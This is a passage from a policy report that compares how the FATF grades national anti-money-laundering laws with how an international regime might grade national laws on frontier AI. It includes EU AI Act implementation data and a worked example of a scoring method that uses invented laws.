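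Littrell concedes that fitting so many variables to 61 countries could be called "data torture", and that a difference in grades does not prove prejudice. Poor countries and small islands may really do worse. Part of the gap between the islands' ratings for laws and for effectiveness may also arise because the FATF updates the former between evaluations but usually not the latter. An island that passed better laws after a bad evaluation would usually keep its low effectiveness rating until the next one. However, the researchers who emailed company formation firms found that those in the Cayman Islands checked customers much more often than American ones. Customer checks are only one of the FATF's concerns, but this finding suggests that the effectiveness ranking may undervalue some islands.

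None of the 19 jurisdictions on the grey list in early 2021 was an FATF member, but the list looks less one-sided over a longer period. Iceland, a rich member, had left it in October 2020, and the FATF later added two other members, Türkiye in October 2021 and South Africa in February 2023. Monaco and Kuwait also show that wealth doesn't keep a country off the list. Kuwait, which the FATF added in February 2026, is the better example because Monaco is tiny. But no G7 country has ever been on the grey list.

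American company law is the best test of whether a very powerful state can escape scrutiny. The FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) praised the country's investigators but found serious gaps in their ability to find out promptly who owned companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies to report their owners to the US Treasury. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how the Treasury later narrowed the rules, although Congress had not repealed the Act.

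| Date | Event | Rating on company ownership (Recommendation 24) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The FATF publishes its evaluation | Non-compliant |
| January 2021 | The Act becomes law over President Trump's veto | Non-compliant |
| January 2024 | The duty to report takes effect | Non-compliant |
| March 2024 | The FATF re-rates the law | Largely compliant |
| March 2025 | The Treasury exempts domestic companies | Largely compliant |
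| August 2026 | The Treasury makes the exemption permanent | Largely compliant |
| December 2026 | The FATF publishes its new evaluation | Partially compliant |

The United States got its upgrade only in its seventh report under enhanced follow-up, according to the FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024). It kept the better rating for about 20 months after the Treasury exempted most of the companies the law was meant to cover, so the ratings table would have badly misled readers during that period.

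The new evaluation was published on 1 December 2026, after a visit in March. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft 2026) reports that the assessors estimated the rules now covered 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies originally intended. They said the United States had not shown that this reduced coverage was proportionate to its risks, and told it to remove the exemption for reporting on US persons. They rated effectiveness on company ownership low, as in 2016, and also gave a low rating to the supervision of lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses.

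Other reviewers had already identified the ownership problem. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), published in May by Congress's audit office, called on the Treasury to address the gaps. In June, the OECD asked for changes so that accurate ownership information would be available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026). Their agreement with the FATF makes its finding more likely to be accurate. Rating the shortcomings as only "moderate" may still be too generous when domestic companies are left out, although the assessors did record that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases.

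Before the result, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the FATF would ever grey-list the United States. The FATF put the country back in enhanced follow-up, which was the normal outcome under the published thresholds. The United States had ten low ratings for its laws, and referral for possible listing normally requires 15. Nine of its 11 effectiveness outcomes were in the top two levels. Unless three of the ten low ratings were on core Recommendations, a small country with the same grades would also have avoided referral.

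The thresholds favour a country like the United States, though, because they mostly count failures regardless of how much damage each one does abroad. Anonymous American companies can frustrate investigators anywhere in the world, but the ownership gap still counts as only one or two low ratings. Assessors rating a single Recommendation can let one fundamental gap outweigh everything else, but the referral stage has no equivalent. After the United States weakened its rules in 2025, another government could have nominated it for review, but the FATF has not reported any such nomination.

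The FATF can reply that its listing rules give priority to large economies, and that it publicly downgraded the United States and gave it three years to act. But the Treasury, which had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption, plans to delete information on US persons, citing privacy and data security. If the government later restores the reporting duty, it may have to collect the information again. WealthBriefingAsia reports that a House committee also voted 26 to 25 in April to advance a bill limiting the Act's scope.

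So the FATF was willing to mark down the law of its most powerful member, the United States. It is much less able to penalize the United States for ignoring the result, because banks and investors can hardly avoid using the dollar.

### Laws that governments copy or misuse

The consequences can be strong enough to encourage a weak state to pass laws for show. Halliday, Levi and Reuter describe the third round as essentially an attempt to compel every country to adopt the same regime. Many IMF staff agreed with academic critics that a country without basics such as the rule of law and low corruption was very unlikely to achieve the FATF's aims. Such a country can still copy a model statute that includes a duty to report suspicious transactions, even if the office receiving the reports has no analysts to read them. Vanuatu ranks ninth for its laws and 102nd for effectiveness. Passing laws for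 show would be expected to produce such a gap, but the way the FATF updates ratings could also explain it.

The current method gives countries more freedom to choose how to achieve an outcome. Halliday and colleagues suggested going further by grouping similar countries and giving each group its own recommendations. That would be more realistic than one model law and cheaper than separate advice for every government, but money launderers could look for the group with the lightest rules.

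Misuse is worse than copying, because a government that misuses a law may be fully able to apply it. The FATF wants countries to protect non-profit organisations from people who finance terrorism, and a government can cite that duty when it restricts charities and critics. In October 2022 the FATF took Nicaragua off the grey list because the country had completed its action plan. It did so despite expressing strong concern in the same announcement that misapplication of FATF standards was suppressing the country's non-profit sector.

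The FATF had published a summary of a stocktake of such unintended consequences a year earlier. It identified four problems: banks dropping whole categories of customers, people losing access to financial services, undue targeting of non-profits, and restrictions on human rights. The human rights problems included vague terrorism offences and failures of due process when governments freeze assets. The FATF attributed much of the harm to countries applying its standards wrongly. That is partly fair, but governments that fear the grey list have more reason to over-regulate than to under-regulate.

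The FATF has rewritten Recommendation 8, on non-profits, to reduce that incentive. In 2016 it dropped a statement that these organisations were particularly vulnerable to abuse. Under the 2023 version, countries should identify which organisations fall within the FATF's definition, assess their risks, and adopt only focused and proportionate measures. According to AMLP Forum, the FATF's procedures also include a dedicated process for unintended consequences that affect non-profits.

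Charities can suffer even where the government is not trying to silence them. In an episode of AML Conversations, Ashleigh Subramanian Montgomery of the Charity & Security Network discussed the group's shadow report on the US evaluation. In the report, the group credits American authorities with exceptions for humanitarian work but is still concerned about non-profits' access to financial services, which matters most to groups working in conflict zones. An assessor reading the statute would see the exceptions but could easily miss a bank's refusal to transfer a charity's money.

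### Which safeguards help

Outside review of draft reports mainly improves consistency. A reviewer who knows ten other reports can notice that a team has treated a common gap as unusually serious. But these reviewers mostly see what the government and the assessors give them. Researchers and charities can supply missing information if they take part early enough. RUSI's *Opening the Door* says that the UK is the first country to open its evaluation, due in 2027, to researchers and wider civic engagement.

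The main protection against powerful countries influencing their own grades is that the assessed country has no veto. In the FATF, the country has no vote on its report and no say in who assesses it. The other members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, so a powerful country needs all of them to agree before a draft rating can be improved. The protection is weaker at the listing stage, where an ally can block a public statement.

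Published reasons make it harder for a government to misrepresent its grade. On 6 November 2026 the Treasury announced that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. Outsiders could not read the full findings on company ownership until 1 December, when Pycraft could then compare the Treasury's headline with the assessors' criticism. Publishing the report on the day of adoption would stop a government from describing it before others can read it, but would mean skipping the final quality check. Charities can also use published reasons to check a minister's claim that the FATF demanded a harsh new law.

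These three safeguards do little to ensure validity. To find out whether good grades go with less crime, researchers need evidence that neither the government nor the assessors produced, such as replies to test emails sent in the names of invented customers. Consistency would be easier to measure. A second team could rate the laws of every tenth country from the documents alone, and the regime could publish how often the two teams agreed.

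## What an AI regime would have to grade

A second team of assessors can check the first team's work only if both start from the same list of duties. Hardly any such lists exist for AI. The first binding treaty on AI is not yet in force, and most of the evidence on how governments carry out shared AI rules comes from the EU.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is open to countries outside Europe. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide legal remedies, require risk management and set up oversight bodies.

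By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* recorded only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) received it on 15 May. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three European governments still have to ratify.

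Even with the convention in force, it would be hard to grade how completely a party had implemented it. Parties can use legislative, administrative or other measures, so a missing statute does not prove a breach. For private companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly, as Norway has declared it will, or address the risks through other appropriate measures, as Ukraine has declared it will. The EU says it will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. If Norwegian law left companies out of one obligation, a reviewer could call it incomplete, but Ukraine could answer the same criticism by pointing to another measure.

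The convention's monitoring relies on self-reporting. Article 24 requires each party to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The convention provides for no grades or penalties and sets no specific duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Both are voluntary, so neither obliges a state to pass laws.

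No formal negotiations on a binding frontier AI agreement appear to be under way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the signatures of 20 other countries and the EU's backing. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an agreement despite opposition from Washington, and mentioned talks in the G7 and elsewhere. In late November, Brussels was looking at a possible global deal after the US midterm elections (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

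### How EU states have carried out the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 is an EU regulation, so it applies directly, but it leaves much to national governments. An analyst writing in the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counted 88 national responsibilities.

Some of these were due by 2 August 2025, when each member state had to have set penalties and designated two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale.

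Most states missed the deadline for designating their authorities, and probably no more than six of the 27 met it. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025), a study of the designations, found that the majority were behind schedule one week before the deadline. Ireland announced its authorities in mid-September, and *Ready, set, regulate* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, counted it among the first six states to reach that stage.

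By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine states had designated both authorities, according to a tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The tracker listed another 12 in a middle category and six as having designated neither. The middle category is generous, since only one of its 12 states, Spain, had an authority in place. Poland's bill had passed the lower house of parliament, but Portugal had little more than a minister's announcement, and Latvia had a report with recommendations. FATF assessors ignore bills, so they would have given no credit to the other 11, which include France and Germany.

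However, all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act. Governments could usually do this by listing existing institutions, such as an ombudsman or a data protection authority. Similarly, according to the OPCW's figures, nearly every state has a National Authority, but far fewer have a complete law.

States with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as a single point of contact, and the Commission keeps its own public list of these contact points. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found eight of the 27 on the list in March 2026. The European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed eight in April, three of which awaited a final national decision. The two trackers disagree about six countries.

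| Country | Commission's list, April 2026 | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta | No contact point | Both authorities designated |
| Slovenia | Contact point awaiting final decision | Both authorities designated |
| Latvia | Contact point, with no caveat | Recommendations only |

The two-month gap between the lists cannot explain all of this, because Denmark's law took effect in August 2025 and Finland's in January 2026. Perhaps some governments appointed an authority without notifying the Commission, or the Commission was slow to update its page.

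Denmark's position is even less clear. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not yet designated national supervision and had no route for complaints, just as new transparency rules for chatbots and manipulated images took effect. This may be because the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. In that case, Denmark had designated authorities for some duties but not others, which a single label such as "clear" cannot show. Two careful trackers that can't agree on whether a government has appointed an agency will find it much harder to agree on whether its law conforms.

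Neither list covers penalties. The Commission relies partly on governments' own accounts to learn whether the authorities can do their job. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities* that the Commission sent governments a template for assessing the adequacy of their authorities and asked them to justify how they had organised supervision. The authorities must also report to the Commission every year.

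The Commission has acted quickly under other laws against governments that missed deadlines. In April 2024, about ten weeks after the deadline for naming coordinators under the Digital Services Act, it sent formal notices to six countries. Agence Europe reported that Estonia, Poland and Slovakia had not named a coordinator, while Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal had named one but not given it the necessary powers. A reviewer of AI laws should also distinguish between these failures, because a country can look compliant on a list of agencies even if its agency lacks powers. For the AI Act, the Commission mentioned infringement proceedings only as a possibility on its April 2026 page.

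This kind of lateness is also common. According to Agence Europe, the Commission sent notices to 18 states over the coordinators required by another law, the Data Governance Act. Fourteen of them were also among the 18 that had not designated both AI authorities by June 2026. Two random sets of 18 countries out of 27 would share 12 on average, so an overlap of 14 is only weak evidence that the same states are habitually late.

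The Act is a poor test of national law on frontier developers, because the Commission alone enforces its rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A worldwide regime would have no central enforcer, so it would depend on national law for the duties that the EU centralised.

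The EU also had one directly applicable text, a fixed deadline and a court, but only a third of its members had designated both authorities within ten months after the deadline. Progress under a treaty without those advantages would probably be slower. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) argues that enforcement now tests the EU's single market more than differences between national rules do.

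### Proposals for reviewing national AI laws

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed proposal, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than companies. The IAIO would check whether a country had adopted international standards in its statutes and could reliably enforce them. It would probably also assess outcomes, as the FATF does.

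They sketch three licences that national law might have to require. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations. Companies that train such models would need the second, which would depend on their security and past compliance. Data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips, would need the third and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

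Certified countries could refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. This is modeled on aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which each country chooses whether to restrict trade, from a strong version, in which a country must write the restrictions into law before it can be certified.

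The strong version is meant to make punishment the default. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that others bear the cost. If the restrictions are already in every member's law, trade stops automatically when a country loses its certificate, and governments would have to act together to keep it going. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version is harder to launch, and that the departure of a major market could start a collapse.

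*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes peer review instead. Governments and large AI companies would agree on non-binding standards in a forum based on the G20, and members would review one another's regulators. Countries that did badly would face political pressure and might lose investment, much as they do under the FATF.

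The SCSP's voting rules would make it hard to criticise a leading AI power. States together would have twice as many votes as companies, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying companies it hosts. Suppose 20 companies qualify, with one vote each, and 12 are in one country. That country would have about 24 of the 40 state votes. If its companies voted with it, together they would have about 36 of the 60 votes, enough for a simple majority on the standards for its own law.

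In 2025, Haydn Belfield, a British AI governance researcher, proposed an international AI agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier AI. Under an accompanying agreement, a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. This restriction is narrower than a ban on goods made with AI and would be easier for customs officers to apply.

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar suggests that the G7's Hiroshima AI Process could grow in the same way as the FATF, which began in the G7 and later admitted China. The G7 started the AI process in 2023 and published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. National AI safety institutes could play the part of financial intelligence units, the offices that receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. But Shankar concedes that grey-listing does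 not transfer easily. G7 governments might limit a risky country's access to advanced AI or cloud computing, though they would first have to align their own policies.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Against what standard | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Minimum standards in national law, and capacity to enforce them | Import and export restrictions |
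| SCSP | Other members of the forum | Non-binding common rules | Political pressure, lost investment |
| Belfield | A new international agency | Rules for frontier AI | No imports of advanced chips |
| Shankar | A G7 process modelled on the FATF | The Hiroshima principles and code, as a starting point | Possibly limited access to AI or cloud services |

None of the proposals can work until governments agree on a standard. Trager and colleagues say certification depends on enough international consensus about minimum rules, though Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, say a few major players could begin. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which draws on studies of several existing institutions, suggests asking which of their functions AI needs instead of which institution to copy. One function it finds in ICAO, the FATF and the International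 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is the consistent implementation of common standards.

### A few powerful states

The FATF can put pressure on most countries because they need access to banks in large economies. In frontier AI, the countries whose laws matter most are also the largest markets and sources of technology. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to refuse American AI and much of what American companies make with it. Few would, and the FATF's experience with American rules on company ownership suggests that a bad grade alone might not lead the United States to change its law.

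Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. To keep the states with the most advanced AI industries involved, they suggest reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They point out that the major powers share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from smaller actors. The SCSP wants China in its forum from the start, partly to discourage it from organising a rival one. These measures make membership more attractive, but they give the most powerful states more influence over the standards their own laws must meet.

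Because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries, reviewers could spend months on those countries' laws, which neither the FATF nor the OPCW can do for its whole membership. Other countries would still need reviewing, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a stolen copy could run almost anywhere. Trager and colleagues would let smaller states ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which could help governments that lack expertise. A company's home state would still need a law that lets it punish violations.

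Trade restrictions may be the weakest part of the plan in practice. So many companies now use AI that a ban on goods with uncertified AI in their supply chains could reach almost any product, though chips are easier to trace. Trager and colleagues do cite research by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties with trade or finance provisions more likely to achieve their aims.

### Thresholds that go out of date

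A duty such as "license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations" is easy to check in a statute, but better algorithms let developers achieve the same capability with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years it would be 3⁵, or 243, times smaller, and a model as capable as those the threshold first covered would need only about 4 × 10²¹ operations. The law would still match the treaty's original wording, but it would not cover that model. A five-year delay in updating the law is realistic, judging by how slowly states have updated their lists of controlled chemicals.

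Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to adjust the threshold and pass changes quickly to national regulators. They accept that setting a good threshold requires knowing how efficient the latest algorithms are, which developers may want to hide. A regulator could estimate this without seeing the algorithms, by comparing how much computing a model used with how well it performs on tests. That would help the IAIO choose a new threshold, but a national law that fixes the old one would still need amending.

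### Secret evidence

Secrecy hardly affects a review of legal texts, because statutes are normally public. It becomes a problem when reviewers ask whether a regulator examined a model properly. To judge that, they may need information about security tests, training methods or dangerous capabilities that the company wants to keep from competitors. Its government also wants to keep this information from rival states, some of which might supply the peer reviewers.

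Trager and colleagues reply that the national regulator would inspect the company, and the IAIO would assess only the regulator. If the IAIO needed sensitive information, it could copy the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as confidentiality agreements, access for only a few staff and private briefings for the director general. A country could also recommend a standard without fully explaining why it was necessary. Trager and colleagues admit that these procedures probably would not solve the problem completely, and that leading states might sometimes refuse to share information even when sharing it would benefit the public.

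Their plan excludes military work. It defines civilian AI as everything except systems built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. The exclusion makes agreement more likely, but a government could remove a laboratory's most dangerous project from review by bringing the laboratory under its direct authority. Assessors would need to see how national law defines the exception and who decides when it applies.

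### Laws at two levels

In a federal country, AI law may come from the central government, the states or provinces, or both. California, for example, passed its own law on frontier developers in 2025. A reviewer grading the United States would need to read state statutes as well as federal ones, and credit California's law only for the developers it covers.

Existing reviewers already deal with laws made at more than one level of government, as the FATF does when it rates EU members. The European Commission's *December infringements package* (2025) identified faults in Belgian drinking water law at the federal level and in all three regions, and the Commission sent its formal notice to Belgium as a whole. The national government answers for every level, even if the constitution does not let it amend a regional law.

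Trager and colleagues would let each country choose its own regulatory mechanism, so state laws could count. The share of frontier developers and large data centres that those laws cover would then matter more than the number of states that had passed one. A grade based on state laws could also change suddenly, because a national legislature might override them without replacing them.

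## A worked method for grading national AI laws

The Council of Europe's convention contains no duty precise enough to show how a grade would work. This example therefore uses an invented duty, three invented national laws and invented scores. The duty reads:

*Each party shall require developers to notify a national authority before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, shall give the authority power to inspect them, and shall penalise developers that do not notify.*

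### Six criteria and three laws

Reviewers could split this duty into six criteria and ask 40 yes-or-no questions about them. Each criterion has one key question, and a law that fails it has a gap that good answers to other questions cannot make up for.

| Criterion | Key question | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|
| Who must notify | Does the duty cover every developer, including state-owned ones? | 4 |
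| Which models | Is the threshold no higher than the treaty's? | 6 |
| Notice before training | Must developers notify before they start? | 10 |
| Authority | Does a named authority receive the notices? | 6 |
| Inspection | Can inspectors enter and see records without the developer's consent? | 8 |
| Penalties | Can the state punish a developer that does not notify? | 6 |

In the first country, parliament has passed a short act that covers the whole duty, but in two years no official has applied it. The second country has no act. Its technology ministry has issued detailed guidance on how developers should notify, but developers are free to ignore it. The third country has the most thorough act, with strong inspection powers and heavy fines, but one clause exempts state-owned laboratories.

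| Questions passed | Unused act | Guidance | Act with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notify (4) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Which models (6) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Notice before training (10) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Authority (6) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Inspection (8) | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Penalties (6) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total (40) | 34 | 30 | 39 |

The unused act loses marks mainly because it is short. For example, it doesn't specify what a notice must contain, and it fixes the threshold in the statute with no quick way to change it. The guidance describes inspection visits in detail but gives nobody the right to insist on one. The only penalty in the guidance is that the ministry may publish the names of developers that fail to notify, which the reviewers do not count as a punishment. The third country's act fails only the question about state-owned developers.

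### Why the order changes

| Method | Unused act | Guidance | Act with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage checklist | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Percentage score | 85% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Four-level rating, before the cap | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Compliant |
| Four-level rating, after the cap | Largely compliant | Non-compliant | Partially compliant |

To apply the checklist, a reviewer looks for a passage meeting each of the six criteria. The guidance has all six, so it ties with the unused act. The third country's act comes last because one criterion requires a passage covering every developer, and the act exempts some. If that criterion had required only a definition of who must notify, all three would have scored six. If the reviewer had first checked for legal force, the guidance would have been excluded.

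The percentage is the number of questions passed divided by 40. The act that exempts state-owned laboratories ranks first because it fails only one question. It would still score 97.5% even if those laboratories trained most of the country's largest models. ICAO's aviation score has the same weakness.

The rating starts from the percentage. A law with 95% or more is compliant, one with at least 80% is largely compliant, one with at least 60% is partially compliant, and anything lower is non-compliant. The cap then applies, so a law that fails one key question can't rate higher than partially compliant, and a law that fails two or more is non-compliant. The exemption therefore lowers the third country's rating by two levels. The guidance is non-compliant because it fails three key questions, since developers need not notify, inspectors can't insist on entry and the state can't punish anyone.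 FATF assessors can also let one serious gap decide a rating, but they rely on judgement, whereas a written rule lets outsiders check the result.

Giving the important questions more weight would not achieve the same result. If the question about state-owned developers counted as much as ten ordinary ones, the binding act with its one exemption would fall to 39 out of 49, or about 80%. The non-binding guidance would rise to the same score, because it covers state-owned laboratories on paper.

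Percentages are still useful for tracking a group of countries over time, especially if reviewers count different failures separately. The European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard reports separate deficits for late and incorrect transposition. At the end of 2025, the deficit for incorrect transposition was 1.1%, and nine member states, including France and Germany, had high deficits of both kinds.

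The main objection to a cap is that exempting one small institute with a few old chips lowers the grade as much as exempting the country's largest developer. The regime could let assessors raise the grade one level if the government proves that no exempt laboratory could train a model above the threshold. Assessors should give written reasons, and the increase should lapse at the next review, because a laboratory can buy or rent more computing power.

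Assessors would also have to compare the exemption with the treaty's scope. Under a treaty that excluded military work, as Trager and colleagues propose, the third country could lawfully exempt a weapons laboratory but not a state-owned company that sells a chatbot, because state ownership alone does not make the work military.

### Adding an effectiveness test

Suppose reviewers return after two years and find the following.

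| | Unused act | Guidance | Act with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above the threshold | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Runs notified in advance | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Inspections | 0 | 2, by invitation | 5 |
| Fines | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effectiveness | Low | Moderate | Moderate |

The law with the best capped rating now comes last on the share of runs notified. Its authority has no staff, and developers know this. The guidance does best, at 80%. In the third country, private developers carried out 13 of the 20 runs and notified 12, and the authority fined the developer that failed to notify the other one. The remaining seven runs took place in exempt laboratories, so only 60% of all runs were notified.

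Developers in the second country notify voluntarily, so these results alone do not show that guidance is enough. Two developers did not notify, and nothing happened to them. Others could stop within a week if a rival's secrecy began to look like an advantage, and the authority could do nothing about it. The text rating reflects that risk, but the results so far do not. The European Parliament (2026) similarly considers EU law effective only if states both transpose it properly and apply it.

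The number of training runs is the least certain figure in the table, because an authority doesn't know which developers should have notified it but didn't. Reviewers would have to estimate the total from chip sales, electricity use and the models that companies release. If the second country had 16 runs instead of ten, its share would fall from 80% to 50%. The report should give a range and explain how the reviewers estimated it.

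With two separate grades, each country can see what to fix. The first country needs to hire inspectors, the second needs to pass a statute, and the third needs to repeal or narrow one clause.

### Who assesses, and what governments file

Most of the 40 questions are about whether a law contains a particular power, so a permanent secretariat should grade the text. To judge effectiveness, the secretariat would need people who have worked in a regulator or a prosecutor's office, and governments would have to lend them.

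Experienced AI regulators are likely to come from the few countries whose companies compete with one another. If they served as assessors, their governments could use a review to learn about a rival's technology, but without them the team might not recognise a weak inspection. A mixed team led by the secretariat is probably the best answer. Experts from competing countries would help to assess the law and interview officials, but only the secretariat's own staff would see files about particular developers.

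The country under review should be able to comment on the draft but not block it, and other members should be able to overturn a grade only by consensus, as in the FATF. Powerful governments may dislike this enough to stay out, and a regime without the main AI powers would cover little frontier AI development. But if a government could veto its own grade, other countries would have no reason to rely on the result.

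Each government should file:

- the text of every relevant law and regulation in force, with a translation if necessary;
- a table linking the provisions to the 40 questions, including their legal force and any exemptions;
- yearly figures on notices, inspections, penalties and staff;
- any court ruling that changes how the law applies.

A country with no large developer or data centre could submit a shorter report on the last two items, since a small ministry would otherwise spend more time reporting than regulating. The country would still need the law, because a large developer could set up there later.

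If a government does not reply, its entry should read "not shown" and give the date of its last answer. The OPCW instead keeps the government's old status. Assessors also need a "cannot determine" answer for cases such as British bribery law in 1999, where no court had settled the point. Neither answer should count as a pass, but readers should be able to tell both from a proven gap.

### Countries that host most of the computing

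A gap in the law matters more in a country where developers train many frontier models. Suppose 45 of a treaty's 50 parties have good laws, and the other five host 80% of the computing used to train large models. Then 90% of the parties have good laws, but those laws cover only 20% of the computing.

Each country's grade could take account of the risk from its AI activity, much as the FATF gives more weight to gaps in a country's riskiest sectors. A missing inspection power would then lower the grade of a country with large data centres more than that of a country with none. The argument for this is that the grade would reflect the danger to other countries.

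Grading laws more strictly in countries with more computing would give identical statutes different grades, which the larger country would resent and readers would find hard to interpret. Lenient grades for countries with little computing would also encourage developers to build there. It would be better to grade every text by the same rule and use computing to decide how often to review a country. Major hosts might have a full review every two years and others every six, with an early review if a large data centre opens. The regime should publish two overall figures, one that counts every country equally and one that weights countries by their computing.

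This requires reasonable estimates of where the computing power is. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a register of who owns specialised AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each piece. Without a register, governments would themselves supply the figures that determine how closely others monitor them.

The same estimates would help with federal countries. Regional laws should earn full marks only if together they cover the whole territory, because otherwise a developer could move its next training run to a region without such a law. Suppose two provinces have laws that meet every criterion, and together they host 70% of a country's large data centres. The country would fail the key question on who must notify, and the cap would limit its grade to partially compliant. The report should still state the 70%, because the laws bind most of the country's developers and make it much safer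 than a country with no law. A national act that overrides the provincial laws should trigger a new review at once.

### When the threshold changes

Suppose the parties lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations because developers now need less computing to reach the same capability. The unused act still contains the old number, so it loses marks on one question and its score falls from 85% to 82.5%. Although the score falls only slightly, this is a key question, so the cap lowers the act's grade to partially compliant, the same as the act with the exemption. The third country's act refers to the treaty's threshold as amended, so its grade does not change. The ministry in the second country only needs to edit its guidance, which is one advantage of guidance.

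An AI regime could discourage delays like the one that followed the change to the chemical weapons Schedules by giving every grade an expiry date tied to the amendment. Governments would have, say, six months to file an updated text, and during that time the public table would show the old grade with a note that it refers to the old threshold. After that, a law that still used the old threshold would automatically fail the key question.

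Six months is too short for most parliaments to amend a law, and some constitutions would not let the law follow the treaty automatically. As a workable compromise, parliament could authorise a minister to change the threshold by regulation, within limits set in the act. The regulation would be published like any other national law, so developers would know what applies to them. One of the six questions on which models the law covers should be whether this power exists, because reviewers can check that before the threshold first changes.

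### Secret evidence

Grading the text of a law requires little secrecy. If a government says that a classified decree fills a gap, assessors should not give credit for it, because developers can't obey a rule they can't read. Secret exemptions are harder to handle, since assessors may never learn of them. Governments should have to declare that the list they file is complete, and a false declaration should reopen the grade.

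Effectiveness is harder to judge without seeing how the authority handled real notices, but Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier laboratories' technology. The secretariat could reduce that risk by reading a random sample of files at the national authority's office and taking no copies.

If an authority has 40 files and handled eight of them badly, a reader who picks ten at random has about a 92% chance of opening at least one of the eight. This assumes that the authority produces all 40 files and that the reader would recognise a bad one. An authority could hide a case by leaving it off its list of files, so readers should also check the list against public sources.

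Some governments will refuse even this. The argument for marking them down is that the country must bear the burden of proof, since otherwise it could declare any awkward file a state secret. But a government may have honest security reasons for refusing, and the most advanced laboratories will produce the most sensitive files. Holding such a country's effectiveness rating at "moderate", with a public note that reviewers could not verify its files, would give it a reason to cooperate without implying that its regulator has failed.

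### After a failing grade

A country fails under this scheme if it is rated non-compliant or still fails a key question after the deadline for correcting it. The regime should respond first by offering help. The second country may only need a model statute and a few weeks with someone who has drafted one, whereas the third evidently has good drafters and chose the exemption. If both still fail after two years, the regime should name them publicly.

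It is harder to decide whether restrictions on chips or other trade should follow automatically. Automatic penalties prevent a powerful country's allies from protecting it. But an assessor's error could then trigger economic sanctions, and few governments would join if one disputed answer could cut off their supply of chips. Governments would more readily accept a regime that published results automatically but put trade restrictions to a vote. The vote would probably spare the most powerful states, though, so the regime would rely on publicity in the cases that matter most.

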